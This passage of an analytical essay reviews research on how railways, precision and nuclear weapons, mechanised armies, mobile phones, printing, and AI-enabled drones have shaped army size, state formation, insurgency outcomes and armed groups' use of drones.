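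Onorato and colleagues tested three possible turning points: 1789, the start of the French Revolution; 1859, when France first made major military use of railways; and 1970, around the time modern cruise missiles became practical. They found no general rise in army size after 1789, although many historians credit the Revolution with inventing the "nation in arms". After 1859, great powers at war had on average two million more men in their forces, and the share of the population serving rose by two percentage points. After 1970, that share fell back to roughly its level before the railways. The suggested reason is that a country able to hit distant targets precisely needs fewer soldiers near them, and massing soldiers makes them easier to hit.

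Dates alone are weak evidence because much else changed in those years, so the researchers added the length of each country's railway track and whether it owned cruise missiles. More track was associated with larger forces and cruise missiles with smaller ones, and the two dates were no longer statistically significant. Causation might still run the other way if governments that wanted big armies built more railways. Onorato and colleagues cite the economic historian Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to nationalise their railways and influence the choice of routes but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track.

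The missile result has no comparable defence, and great powers fought few wars after 1970. The results look similar if the last turning point moves to 1957, the year of the first operational intercontinental missile. It is therefore unclear from the data whether precision weapons or nuclear weapons shrank armies.

### Soldiers, votes and public services

Railways let states put a tenth or more of their people in uniform, and armies that large required the cooperation of groups that had previously avoided service. Conscription had long existed, but the rich could usually escape it or pay a substitute. Onorato and colleagues date universal conscription to 1868 in Austria, 1874 in Russia, 1905 in France (apart from a brief episode in the 1790s) and 1916 in Britain. Prussia had adopted it, at least nominally, in 1813.

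According to an argument going back to an Athenian text of the fifth century BCE, rulers who need many people to fight have to give them something in return. Several countries introduced universal suffrage around the First World War. Many scholars trace the welfare state to the mass wars of the twentieth century, which also coincided with more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the rich. Rulers can also make concessions without introducing democracy. In the 1940s, China's Communist army recruited peasants in areas where land reform had abolished the landlords' privileges.

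The evidence for this bargain is mostly about timing, and causation could run either way, since people who already have rights may be more willing to fight. Rulers can also use armies to take rights away. Spruyt (2007), in *War, trade and state formation*, recounts the historian Otto Hintze's argument that a standing army raised against foreign enemies can also put down opponents at home, which a navy cannot easily do. Prussia's rulers and landowners allied against threats from Sweden, Austria and Russia, and used that alliance to impose serfdom. Soldiers probably gain most when a ruler needs a large part of the population to fight and cannot simply force them to.

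After 1945, the link between military threats and taxation became less direct. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* (Goenaga and von Hagen-Jamar, 2016) studied two centuries of data and found that between 1815 and 1945 rivalry with another state had no significant effect on taxes by itself. After 1945, democracies with strong allies at first responded to military pressure by lowering taxes. They moved spending towards social programmes and in the long run collected more tax than before. Autocracies with strong allies raised taxes quickly but failed to build lasting fiscal institutions. Governments that no longer need soldiers have one less reason to offer their citizens generous terms, but these democracies have so far kept up social spending without mass armies.

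### War and the map of Europe

A state can grow by taxing its people more heavily or by taking over more land. Charles Tilly argued that war led states to do both. In *War Did Make States*, Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023) tested the claim about land by matching 346 wars between European states with changes in their borders from 1490 to 1790. They were partly replying to the political scientist Scott Abramson, who had found that the typical state became smaller over the centuries and that trade and urban growth explained state size better than war did.

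The two sides measure size differently. One looks at the typical state, which is small on a continent with a few great powers and two hundred tiny principalities, even if the great powers hold nearly all the land. Cederman and colleagues instead add up the squares of each state's share of Europe's territory. The total is the probability that two places chosen at random belong to the same state, so two states of equal size would give 0.5. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, while the number of states fell only from 263 to 215.

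To see whether war caused the change, the researchers compared every pair of states in every five-year period, more than three million observations in all. Larger states gained land from smaller ones much faster when the two were at war, and states that had already gained land through war went on to gain more. The second result holds when the researchers compare each pair only with itself at other times, but not in a similar test on individual countries, where the estimate is too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that military losses led to further losses is also weaker.

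Prussia and Russia grew mostly by war, while the Habsburgs acquired Bohemia and much of Hungary largely by marriage and bargaining, then conquered large areas from the Ottomans. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by fighting. Small states were the most likely to disappear in wartime, but large states were the most likely to disappear in peacetime, partly because their ruling families merged. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that war and state size reinforced each other and that no statistical technique can fully separate them over three centuries.

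Cederman and colleagues' longer series, from a different atlas, is harder to reconcile with the idea that weapons determine the size of states. Concentration stayed above 0.3 through the nineteenth century and briefly reached about 0.37 during the Second World War. It then averaged 0.26 during the Cold War and fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, a level last seen in the early seventeenth century. Aircraft, tanks and missiles were far more expensive than cannon, so Tilly's logic implies that states should have become even larger. Cederman and colleagues suggest that nationalism, demands for self-determination and a growing norm against conquest outweighed the effect of weapons costs.

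### Trade, recognition and the timing of gunpowder

DeVries notes in *Early modern military technology* that historians broadly agree gunpowder shaped every part of early modern warfare, from fortresses and naval combat to the rise of national armies. This does not show that gunpowder created the governments that paid for those armies. Norman administrators and French kings had built effective institutions by the thirteenth century, before the great changes in military technology, and Spruyt takes this as a reason to doubt that war was the only or even the main cause of such governments.

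The cost of war had started to rise before guns mattered much. Spruyt cites some calculations that equipping one knight took roughly the labour of 500 commoners. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, foot soldiers and English longbowmen began to defeat knights. Each man cost far less to equip than a knight, but an army needed so many of them that total costs rose. These cheaper weapons therefore increased the advantage of rulers who could raise money, as the musket later did.

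Spruyt also doubts Tilly's account of kings as sellers of protection who beat their competitors. Medieval kings were often weak, so if subjects had cared only about who protected them best, many warlords should have become kings. That seldom happened, and royal families lasted a long time.

In the late Middle Ages, territorial states competed with city-states and with leagues of trading cities such as the Hanseatic League. By about 1650 the cities had lost. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argues that sovereign states won because they lowered transaction costs and could keep their promises. A king could standardise coins, weights and measures across his territory, and could stop his subjects from taking the benefits of a treaty while ignoring its terms. A league had no fixed borders and often no clear head, so a foreign government could not be sure that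 its envoy spoke for every member. States also preferred to deal with other states, which further weakened the leagues. Some towns and princes then copied the territorial state, and others joined one.

Trade and war are hard to separate in this account, because Spruyt agrees that a more orderly economy also made a state better at fighting. Cederman and colleagues still found an effect of war after adding the urban share of each country's population to their analysis, and they regard the rival explanations as mostly complementary. Military competition seems to have determined which states gained land, while trade and administration help to explain why the competitors were territorial states.

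Mutual recognition explains the period since 1945 better than military selection does. The number of independent states has almost quadrupled since the Second World War. Many became independent when a colonial power left and other governments recognised them, without the long wars that had forced European rulers to build tax offices. In parts of Africa, international recognition preserves borders that governments cannot effectively control. A state that lost capacity today might therefore remain weak but recognised for decades, whereas a weak state in eighteenth-century Europe risked partition. Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* defends the view that war makes states, but it also finds that modern wars, which losers as well as winners survive, have contradictory effects on state building.

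### Nuclear weapons and war between great powers

Nuclear weapons cannot explain most of the long decline in the frequency of war, although they are the clearest case of a new technology that might have made war rarer. By Onorato and colleagues' count, the share of years that great powers spent at war had already fallen from 60% in the eighteenth century to 25% in the nineteenth. Over the same period, the average size of their armies at war nearly tripled. Wars became larger as they became less frequent, which is the reverse of what the fragmentation hypothesis predicts for AI.

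No general war among the great powers followed the Second World War, though American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. The simplest explanation is that a nuclear war would destroy more than either side could win. Spruyt gives several causes for the decline of war between states: nuclear weapons and the balance of power made war between great powers unwinnable, the rivalry of two superpowers restrained other conflicts, international law turned against war, and countries no longer needed more land to become rich.

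All of these causes were present during the same eighty years, and there is no world without nuclear weapons for comparison. Chance is also hard to rule out. If the risk of a general war were 2% a year, a run of 81 years without one, from 1945 to 2026, would still occur about one time in five. At 4% a year, it would occur less than one time in 25. These rates are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on what one assumes the risk would otherwise have been. Nuclear weapons very plausibly made leaders more cautious, but how many wars they prevented is unknown, and a single failure of deterrence could cause more deaths than all of those wars would have.

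The number of states multiplied after 1945, and the atomic bomb did not produce the world of a few super-states that Orwell described. The two superpowers did avoid fighting each other directly for four decades, but many of the wars after 1945 were internal conflicts or wars between lesser powers.

### The dispute over drones and AI

Chin (2023), a defence scholar at King's College London, thinks new technology is reversing the old link between war and the state. In his view, the state loses its monopoly on organised violence as robotics, AI and other dual-use technologies become cheaper. He also expects automation to cause mass unemployment, which would reduce governments' revenue and legitimacy just as their armed opponents gained better tools. Violence within industrialised countries would then increase, with foreign states supporting one side or the other.

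Chin concedes that the war in Ukraine challenges this forecast, because it is a war between states that depends on mass and on a government's ability to raise resources. He argues that one war proves little and that the combatants were mostly using older weapons. The second argument has weakened since he wrote. By 2025, according to an analyst quoted in Noah Smith's *The future of war is the future of society* (Noahpinion), drones were causing most daily casualties, and drones and artillery could strike up to 20 to 25 kilometres from the front. Two governments were organising the use of these new weapons in great numbers.

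Smith agrees with Chin that technology will force societies to change, but he does not predict weaker states. He expects drones and AI to make war depend more on capital and knowledge and less on soldiers. If neither side can break through, the side that makes more drones may win. He therefore wants America and its allies to adopt stronger industrial policies, and he thinks China is ahead because it has mastered the whole drone supply chain. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, Smith is predicting higher money sensitivity, while Chin is predicting lower.

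Smith also argues that the largest wars came long after the weapons used in them, once societies had learned to organise around those weapons. Steppe peoples had most of the bow and stirrup technology a thousand years before the Mongol conquests, and cannon and muskets preceded the great wars of the seventeenth century by at least a century. Turchin and colleagues likewise find gaps of three or four centuries between new weapons and the largest empires. Smith says he is no military expert, and he offers examples without a statistical test. But if such delays are normal, the first years of drone warfare are weak evidence of its eventual effect on states, which weakens Chin's case and Smith's equally.

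The military historian Hew Strachan (2026) argues in *War and Technology* that technology has historically changed how armies fight battles without overturning the basic principles of war. He thinks three developments might now amount to a real revolution: the use of tactical nuclear weapons, software that coordinates operations on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere, and the prospect of general AI. He writes about how armed forces should organise and fight, so his argument doesn't establish whether such a revolution would strengthen or weaken states.

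Strachan thinks drones, aircraft and precision missiles have produced a stalemate in Ukraine. Constant surveillance makes surprise difficult, and any large concentration of troops is likely to be destroyed, so the defender has the advantage. A long stalemate would favor the state with more factories, as Smith expects, but it could also tempt a losing government to use a tactical nuclear weapon. Strachan finds it extraordinary that debates about future war almost completely ignore nuclear weapons.

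## How weapons and communications changed rebellion

Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. These wars killed at least 16.2 million people, about five times as many as wars between states did. The typical civil war lasted about six years, compared with less than three months for the typical war between states. Any account of how technology affects war therefore has to explain why small bands of rebels so often survive against much richer governments.

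### Weak governments and small rebel forces

Fearon and Laitin studied civil wars in 161 countries. They counted a conflict as a civil war if a government and an organised group fought over power or policy. The fighting also had to kill at least 1,000 people in total, an average of at least 100 a year, and at least 100 on each side. By this count, civil wars did not break out more often over time. But an average of 2.31 began each year and only 1.85 ended, so the number under way grew, reaching 25 in 1999.

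Most of these wars were insurgencies, which Fearon and Laitin define as guerrilla wars that small, lightly armed bands fight from rural bases. The rebels are almost always weaker than the government at first, and soldiers could destroy them fairly easily if they knew who and where the rebels were. The rebels therefore depend on hiding and on villagers keeping quiet. Villagers may do so out of sympathy for the cause, or out of fear if the rebels know the village well enough to find and punish informers. Under these conditions, 500 to 2,000 active fighters can sustain a long and destructive war, whatever most of the population thinks.

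If that is right, a government's ability to police its countryside should matter more than how many grievances its people have, and the estimates fit this view. The table gives the chance that a civil war will start within ten years in an otherwise typical country.

| Characteristic | Lower-risk country | Higher-risk country |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head | 1% (richest tenth begins here) | 18% (poorest tenth ends here) |
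| Population | 6.4% (1.4 million people) | 16.4% (56.3 million people) |
| Terrain | 6.5% (no mountains) | 13.2% (about half mountainous) |
| Oil | 10% (not a major exporter) | 21% (a third or more of export revenue) |

The odds were also about five times higher in a state's first two years of independence. Among countries with similar incomes, neither ethnic diversity nor democracy made a measurable difference. Data on economic inequality were too poor to rule out anything but a very strong effect.

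This analysis uses income per head as an indirect measure of state weakness. A richer country usually has a better-funded army and police, and more roads into the countryside. But its young men also have better alternatives to joining a rebel band, which would reduce the risk of war even if the government were incompetent. Fearon and Laitin favour the explanation based on government strength, partly because the share of young men and their schooling predict war less well than income does. They admit that this evidence is not decisive.

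Kocher (2010), in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, accepts that poor countries have more civil wars but thinks state capacity is a bad explanation for this. If capacity means the ability to prevent insurgencies, then saying that an insurgency broke out in Afghanistan because the state had little capacity is true by definition and explains nothing. Income also rises with many other features of modern societies, any of which might be the real cause. Kocher would rather study specific things a state has or lacks, such as money, a professional civil service or soldiers, and he sees no reason to expect them to go together.

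Researchers disagree on that last point. Hendrix (2010), in *Measuring state capacity*, compared 15 measures and found three underlying dimensions. He recommends using tax capacity and surveys of civil service quality. Hanson and Sigman used a different method and could reliably identify only one dimension. They also warn against judging capacity by results such as school enrolment or infant mortality, which depend heavily on economic development. The link between poverty and civil war is therefore much better established than the claim that weak government explains it.

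The typical country's income roughly doubled between 1950 and 1999, which by Fearon and Laitin's estimates should have cut the odds of civil war by about 35%, yet new wars began as often as before. They offer three conjectures about what offset the effect of growth: small arms had become easier to get, knowledge of guerrilla methods had spread, or inequality between countries had left a group of persistently poor states at risk. Either of the first two would mean that rebels also grew stronger as governments grew richer, so governments' capacity relative to rebels hardly improved.

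### Why mechanised armies lost to guerrillas

Governments became worse at defeating insurgencies. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005 in which rebels used guerrilla methods and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers defeated the insurgents in 81% of the wars before the First World War and in 40% of those after it. For other states, the rate fell from 80% to 33%.

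Lyall and Wilson attribute much of this decline to tanks, trucks and aircraft. Until the First World War, armies fed themselves largely by buying, requisitioning or stealing supplies where they fought. They were often brutal, but soldiers who dealt with villagers every day learned who held power, which families were feuding and who might collaborate. A mechanised army needs fuel and spare parts that no village can provide, so it brings its supplies from far away and lives on large bases. Many of its soldiers drive and repair vehicles, which leaves fewer to walk through villages. The army therefore lacks local knowledge, a problem Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation", and has trouble telling rebels from civilians. It punishes the wrong people, and some of them decide they would be safer with the rebels.

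Guerrillas may have first become harder to defeat when colonial armies began to rely on railways for supplies, because those armies had less contact with local people. Armies supplied by rail did somewhat worse against guerrillas than armies that only foraged, although the difference is statistically weak.

The evidence for vehicles is stronger. Lyall and Wilson compared the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in government forces a year before each of 167 wars after 1917. The expected chance of victory was 50% lower for the most mechanised quarter of armies than for the least mechanised, though the margin of error runs from 7% to 89%. The pattern also appears among wars that began in the same decade, so the passage of time alone does not explain it.

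Helicopters seem to make an even larger difference. Governments that used more than 25 of them won 4 of their 32 wars after 1945, while other governments won 41 of 103. But a government is more likely to send helicopters to a war that is large, remote or already going badly, so the difficulty of the war may explain both the helicopters and the defeat. This is less of a problem for the vehicle count because it predates the fighting.

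Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004 to see whether machines reduce what soldiers learn. The 4th Infantry Division had one tank or other armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers. The 101st Airborne had one vehicle for every 68 soldiers, and most of its vehicles were unarmoured. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, nearly all on foot, and set up an anonymous telephone line for tips. The task force that included the 4th had 75% more soldiers but sent out only 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. One soldier of the 101st thought it "impossible to conduct 'eye/hand' contact at 20-30 miles an hour".

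Lyall and Wilson themselves call the comparison suggestive. One of them had served in Iraq as a division's chief of plans, and they questioned only 25 soldiers and marines. The 4th also had to control Tikrit, home to Saddam Hussein's family and many of his generals. The 101st, which they rate as more successful, took 161 helicopters to Iraq, while the 4th took 96. That fits poorly with their finding that helicopters are associated with defeat, and suggests that what soldiers do each day matters more than how many machines they have.

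The size of the decline also depends on what counts as winning. Lyall and Wilson record a victory only if the government makes no political concessions, so a compromise counts as a failure. Enterline and Magagnoli, in *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, asked whether foreign powers had beaten insurgents militarily. In 66 cases, the success rate fell from 72% before 1946 to 48% afterwards, a much smaller fall than Lyall and Wilson found. Governments may have become more willing to negotiate as well as less able to win. The spread of nationalism is another possible cause, since after 1917, though not before, foreign occupiers did markedly worse than governments fighting at home.

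In Lyall and Wilson's data, a larger share of the world's military and economic resources improved a state's chances against guerrillas before 1918 but had no clear effect afterwards. The "money sensitivity" of these wars, Gennaioli and Voth's term for how much money affects who wins, seems to have fallen in the same century that wars between industrial powers became more expensive than ever. The fall is uncertain, because the difference between the estimates for the two periods is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and the usual threshold for statistical significance is about two.

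### Outside support and the end of the Cold War

Foreign help explains some outcomes that people might otherwise credit to weapons. Lyall and Wilson found that a government's expected chance of victory was 87% lower against rebels with both foreign aid and a refuge across the border than against rebels with neither. Foreign help can also protect governments. France long promised military support to the rulers of its former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa. According to Fearon and Laitin, civil wars began in those former colonies before 1990 at a rate of 0.65 per hundred country-years, compared with 2.4 in the rest of the region. The difference is suggestive but falls just short of statistical significance once they allow for other causes.

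*International System and Technologies of Rebellion* (Kalyvas and Balcells, 2010) shows how much outside support can change the way civil wars are fought. It sorts them by the weapons on each side. In an irregular war, weaker rebels avoid open battle and use guerrilla methods, as the Taliban did against the Afghan government and NATO. In a conventional war, both sides can fight regular battles. Libya's 2011 civil war became conventional once foreign support and NATO aircraft had offset the government's advantage. In a symmetric non-conventional war, both sides are lightly armed, as when rival factions fought over Somalia.

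Irregular wars predominated during the Cold War and declined sharply after it, while the other two forms became more common. When the two superpowers stopped arming their clients, many rebel movements could no longer sustain a guerrilla campaign, and some governments could no longer field a better army than their opponents. The break-up of multinational states also produced what Kalyvas and Balcells describe as a steep increase in conventional civil wars. A later article on the same data, *Does Warfare Matter*, links the change to the end of the superpower rivalry rather than to differences in countries' incomes, terrain or ethnic make-up.

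Kalyvas and Balcells's account is compatible with Fearon and Laitin's claim that the end of the Cold War was not the reason civil wars were so common in the 1990s, because it explains the kind of war rather than the number. But it does limit how far Lyall and Wilson's findings apply, because their data include only guerrilla wars, which have become less typical.

The change also matters for the fragmentation hypothesis, which predicts something close to these small wars between lightly armed factions. They became more common within a few years, and no new infantry weapon explains the increase, since the Kalashnikov rifle was already more than forty years old in 1990. If small wars multiply again now that armed groups have drones, researchers will have to check whether foreign patrons changed their behaviour at the same time.

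### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Guerrillas need to coordinate with one another and depend on civilians not to inform the army about them. Mobile phones make both coordinating and informing easier, so nobody could be sure in advance which side they would help.

Pierskalla and Hollenbach (2013), in *Technology and Collective Action*, compared maps of phone coverage across Africa with the locations of organised violence and found that coverage substantially raised the probability of violence. The result held in several kinds of statistical test, including some meant to account for the fact that phone companies might have built their networks in places already prone to conflict. They argue that phones help a political group to coordinate and to keep its members cooperating. For example, a leader can bring an attack forward by a day, or check that a distant unit has done what it promised.

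In Iraq, by contrast, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) found in *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword* that better mobile communication reduced insurgent violence. They compared the spread of the mobile network between 2004 and 2009 with records of attacks. Insurgents could use phones for military purposes, even to set off roadside bombs. But soldiers could intercept calls, and Good Authority's *Will cell phones help insurgents or the regimes they oppose* notes that intercepts played a key role in leading American forces to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaida in Iraq. Civilians could also call in tips without their neighbours seeing them walk to an army base.

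Fearon and Laitin's account of insurgency helps explain why tips matter so much. They expected rebels to do better in the countryside because informers in a city can stay anonymous. A phone gives a villager some of that anonymity, and the army needs only one villager to inform, while an attack usually needs several people to cooperate. Suppose twenty villagers know where a bomb-maker lives, and each has a 1% chance of reporting him in a given month. The army then has an 18% chance of hearing from at least one of them. If phones raise each villager's chance to 5%, the army's chance rises to 64%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that villagers decide independently.

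Whether phones do more to help rebels organise or to help people inform on them probably depends on how well the opposing forces can intercept calls and act on tips. American forces in Iraq had the equipment and troops to do both. Many African governments had neither in remote districts, so phones there may have helped armed groups without exposing them to much risk. This explanation fits both results, but neither study tests it directly. The studies also measured different things: Pierskalla and Hollenbach looked at organised violence of many kinds across a continent, while Shapiro and Weidmann looked at attacks in a single insurgency. Reporting could account for part of the African result too, since journalists are more likely to hear about a clash where there is phone coverage.

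Bailard (2015) studied ethnic groups instead of locations. The evidence for two proposed mechanisms linking phones to violence was mixed, and Bailard concluded that the process remained largely a "black box".

Insurgents have reached different conclusions about phones. In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel report that attacks on mobile networks were a central part of insurgent campaigns in Afghanistan and India, whereas insurgents in Iraq threatened companies that failed to keep the network running. Shapiro and Siegel think the difference depends on whether phones do more to help insurgents organise or to help civilians inform on them. Yet Shapiro and Weidmann estimate that the network in Iraq reduced insurgent attacks. The insurgents there may have misjudged its effect, or valued the network for reasons other than its effect on the number of attacks.

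### The printing press as a precedent for AI

AI as a communication technology is usually compared to the printing press. Hammond makes this comparison in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays republished by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He expects widely available AI to be at least as destabilising as the press, which in his view led to civil wars and uprisings and eventually to the modern nation-state.

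Hammond's main example is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. Cheap print let religious dissenters find one another, and it made everyone more aware of how differently their neighbours thought. Hammond acknowledges that the printing press was almost two centuries old by then, but he argues in FAI's essays that the war came just as printed output was beginning to grow rapidly. He supports this with a chart by the economic historian Jeremiah Dittmar. But the chart comes from a paper about the value of printed books to consumers, and it can show only when printing grew, not whether printing caused the war.

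The order of events also complicates Hammond's argument. He dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, when the war was already a year old. Historians usually date it to 1641, when Parliament abolished the Star Chamber, the court that had enforced those controls, and Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The earlier date would help his case by putting the flood of pamphlets before the fighting, but it also means that the press could inflame the political crisis only after the crisis had freed it.

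Economic historians have firmer evidence about print's effect on religion than about its effect on revolt. The economist Jared Rubin found that European cities with a press by 1500 were more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Religious division then contributed to wars in France, Germany and England, so print may well have helped to cause them. But these conflicts began from about seventy years after the invention of the press, if the German Peasants' War of 1524 is included, to almost two hundred years after it. A theory that allows for such different delays can fit nearly any revolt in early modern Europe.

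Large uprisings also occurred without print, which makes the claim even harder to test. The Hussites of Bohemia fought off several crusades in the 1420s, a generation before Gutenberg's press. Around 1600, the Celali rebellions devastated Anatolia, although the Ottoman Empire had almost no printing in Turkish or Arabic until the eighteenth century. A single English example cannot show whether print made uprisings more frequent or more radical on average.

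The second half of Hammond's claim, that print eventually produced stronger states, competes with the gunpowder explanation because printing and the cost of war grew over the same centuries. Print surely helped governments circulate laws and tax forms, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Poland also had presses and its state grew weaker while England's grew stronger.

AI is spreading much faster than the printing press did. If the delay between a new medium and political upheaval depends on how quickly people adopt the medium, any upheaval from AI should come sooner. If it depends on how quickly people change their beliefs and build organisations, the delay could still last decades. The history of print does not show which explanation is right.

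### When a cheap technology has favoured rebels

A cheap technology has helped rebels most when their opponents had no way to counter it or failed to use the one they had. Throughout the twentieth century, governments knew they could counter guerrillas by putting more soldiers on foot among the population. In Vietnam, officials regularly rated hamlets protected by American marines, who lived nearby, as more politically reliable than similar hamlets under mechanised army units. Yet governments prepared for a different kind of war and their armies kept buying vehicles, so the rebels' advantage lasted for decades. Lyall and Wilson point out that Angola, Yemen and other poor states with serious internal threats became as mechanised as the great powers, partly because tanks had become a sign of a modern state.

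Rebels also depend on a steady flow of supplies. A rifle is cheap, but a rebel army needs ammunition every month, and some movements struggled to keep fighting when their patrons withdrew support at the end of the Cold War. AI software is harder to cut off, because no patron can take back an open-weight model once a group has downloaded it. The group still needs chips, electricity, explosives and pay for its fighters. AI could therefore make rebels less dependent on foreign instructors and planners, but no less dependent on foreign money and weapons.

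The government's ability to use the same technology may matter most. The best available evidence for this is the contrast between Iraq and much of Africa, although it is indirect. An army with AI could translate tips from languages none of its soldiers speak and search more intercepted calls than any staff could listen to. That might relieve some of the information starvation that Lyall and Wilson describe. They doubted that any technical shortcut could replace local contact, but they were writing about the equipment of 2003 and 2004.

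But better software would not give villagers a reason to talk. Near the end of their tour in Iraq, officers of the 101st noticed that people were telling them less. The Iraqis knew that the division was about to leave and did not yet trust its replacement.

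## Armed groups with drones, and the conflicts recorded so far

Until recently, the government was usually the only side in a guerrilla war that could attack from the air. Small drones have ended that advantage in many countries. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a December review by an organisation that records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack in the previous five years. They include insurgents, militias, gangs and drug cartels. Of these groups, 58 carried out their first drone attack in 2025, and non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) covers a longer period, from 2018 to 2025, and counts 565 armed groups. Recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold over those years.

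The number of groups using drones shows how widely drones have spread, but not how heavily they are used. A gang that attacked once in 2022 counts as much as a rebel army that flies drones every day, and a country whose rebels are split into dozens of named militias adds more than a country with one large rebel army. ACLED found that aerial warfare worldwide fell by 17% in 2025, mainly because Israel and Turkey reduced their air campaigns in Lebanon and Iraq. It fell even though 58 more groups took up drones that year, which suggests that states still carry out much of the violence from the air.

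### Colombia, Myanmar and the Sahel

ACLED and Colombia's defence ministry have both recorded a steep rise in drone attacks in the country. According to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026), ACLED recorded one attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025. The ministry's figures for the same years are 0, 61 and 333. Its figures for 2024 and 2025 may be higher because it hears about attacks on remote patrols that never reach the press, or because it counts attempts that ACLED leaves out. It also has a reason to stress the threat if it wants money for defences.

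Drone attacks in Colombia increased mostly because armed groups began using drones in new places. They used them in 12 municipalities in 2024 and 41 in 2025, while the average number of attacks per affected municipality rose only from about 3.2 to 3.6, by ACLED's count. Nearly all the major armed groups now seem to have drones. They have mostly used them against police, army patrols and one another, although attacks affecting civilians also rose sharply.

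Myanmar has had one of the world's highest rates of drone use by non-state armed groups since the military coup of February 2021. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026), a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, attributes the drones' rapid spread to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised production and loose networks through which groups teach one another. These sources are harder to cut off than the superpower aid that many rebels depended on during the Cold War.

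African groups began later and on a smaller scale. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) found that armed groups in at least nine African countries had acquired and used drones. From about 2020 the groups used them mainly to scout and to film propaganda, and several later began using them in attacks. JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, has carried out at least 17 armed drone attacks in Burkina Faso, Mali and Togo since September 2023. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA, from its French name), which wants independence for northern Mali, has carried out at least 12 since July 2024. In May 2025 the Islamic State's branch in the Sahel used drones against army positions in Niger, and 64 soldiers died.

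These drone attacks are a small part of the violence in the region, even if observers missed most of them. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, cites ACLED's count of 3,029 violent events and 9,975 deaths in the Sahel and coastal West Africa in 2025. JNIM was responsible for many of them.

The FLA went on to win a more striking victory in April 2026, when it seized the town of Kidal from Malian and Russian troops, according to Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026), a Reuters report from November. Drones may not explain the victory, because separatists had controlled Kidal for years before the army took it in November 2023, and the FLA's known armed drone attacks began only the following year.

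### What AI adds to a cheap drone

All of these cases can be explained without AI. The commercial drones that fighters adapt are inexpensive. allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, puts the price of one popular Chinese series at under $4,910. Armed groups also learn drone skills from people who already have them. Dass cites a UN report that 13 Islamic State trainers from the Middle East reached the Lake Chad basin in late 2024 to help the local branch with drones, which it then used in attacks. JNIM's drone activity increased after an FLA officer with experience of drone operations joined it in mid-2024. Ukrainian military intelligence allegedly supplied and trained Malian rebels whose opponents included Russian troops.

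AI could replace some of this human skill. Software can recognise objects in a camera image, keep a drone on course when jamming cuts its radio link, and let one person direct several drones at once. A group would then need fewer trained pilots and could attack from farther away. Coordinated swarms are the most ambitious use. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that swarms now in operational use range from a few drones to several dozen. It lists seven countries that have tested or fought with swarm-capable systems since 2021, and all the users it names are governments.

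*A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, an essay in The New Atlantis, extrapolates from two drone operations in June 2025 to the future of states. Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia, and Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to disable air defences. In both cases AI helped to select or recognise the targets. The essay predicts that small groups in fragile states will also become able to damage distant infrastructure, leaving some governments with only nominal control of their territory. Stronger states would survive by tightening borders and surveillance. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, some countries would leave the narrow corridor for lawlessness and others for despotism.

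The essay presents this as a thought experiment and acknowledges that perhaps none of it will happen. Its two examples give limited support to the claim about small groups, because the attackers were governments whose intelligence services had prepared in secret for a long time. The drones were cheap compared with the bombers and radars they destroyed, but agents, smuggling routes and reliable information about the targets are much harder to obtain than drones.

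### Fishman's case for stronger small groups

*AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* (Fishman, 2026) makes a more modest argument, which does not depend on rebels matching an intelligence service. Fishman directed research at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous organisations. He now helps run Cinder, which sells safety services to AI developers, and he acknowledges his commercial interest in the subject.

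Armies have long wanted weapons that hit a chosen target from far away. Terrorists could not afford them and used ambushes and suicide attacks instead. Autonomous weapons might give terrorists another option, but these weapons are still unreliable. They may hit the wrong target, an expensive system may fail, and mistakes can do political and moral damage. Fishman expects these problems to restrain governments more than terrorists, who often attack poorly protected civilians and have frequently accepted imprecise weapons.

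A group with such low standards does not need the best AI. Fishman thinks open models will be good enough for many simple tasks. These models run on ordinary devices, users can retrain them for violent purposes, and no company can monitor what a group does with them on its own computer. Governments and large firms will keep a great advantage in developing AI, but he thinks terrorists may be quicker to use a basic version. He compares this to programming, where AI has made good engineers better and also enabled non-engineers to build software.

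Fishman describes a lower minimum cost of fighting, not a lower return on further spending. He concedes that simple autonomous weapons may not change the front in Ukraine, where both sides use concealment and countermeasures. He is concerned instead with attacks on civilians who have neither.

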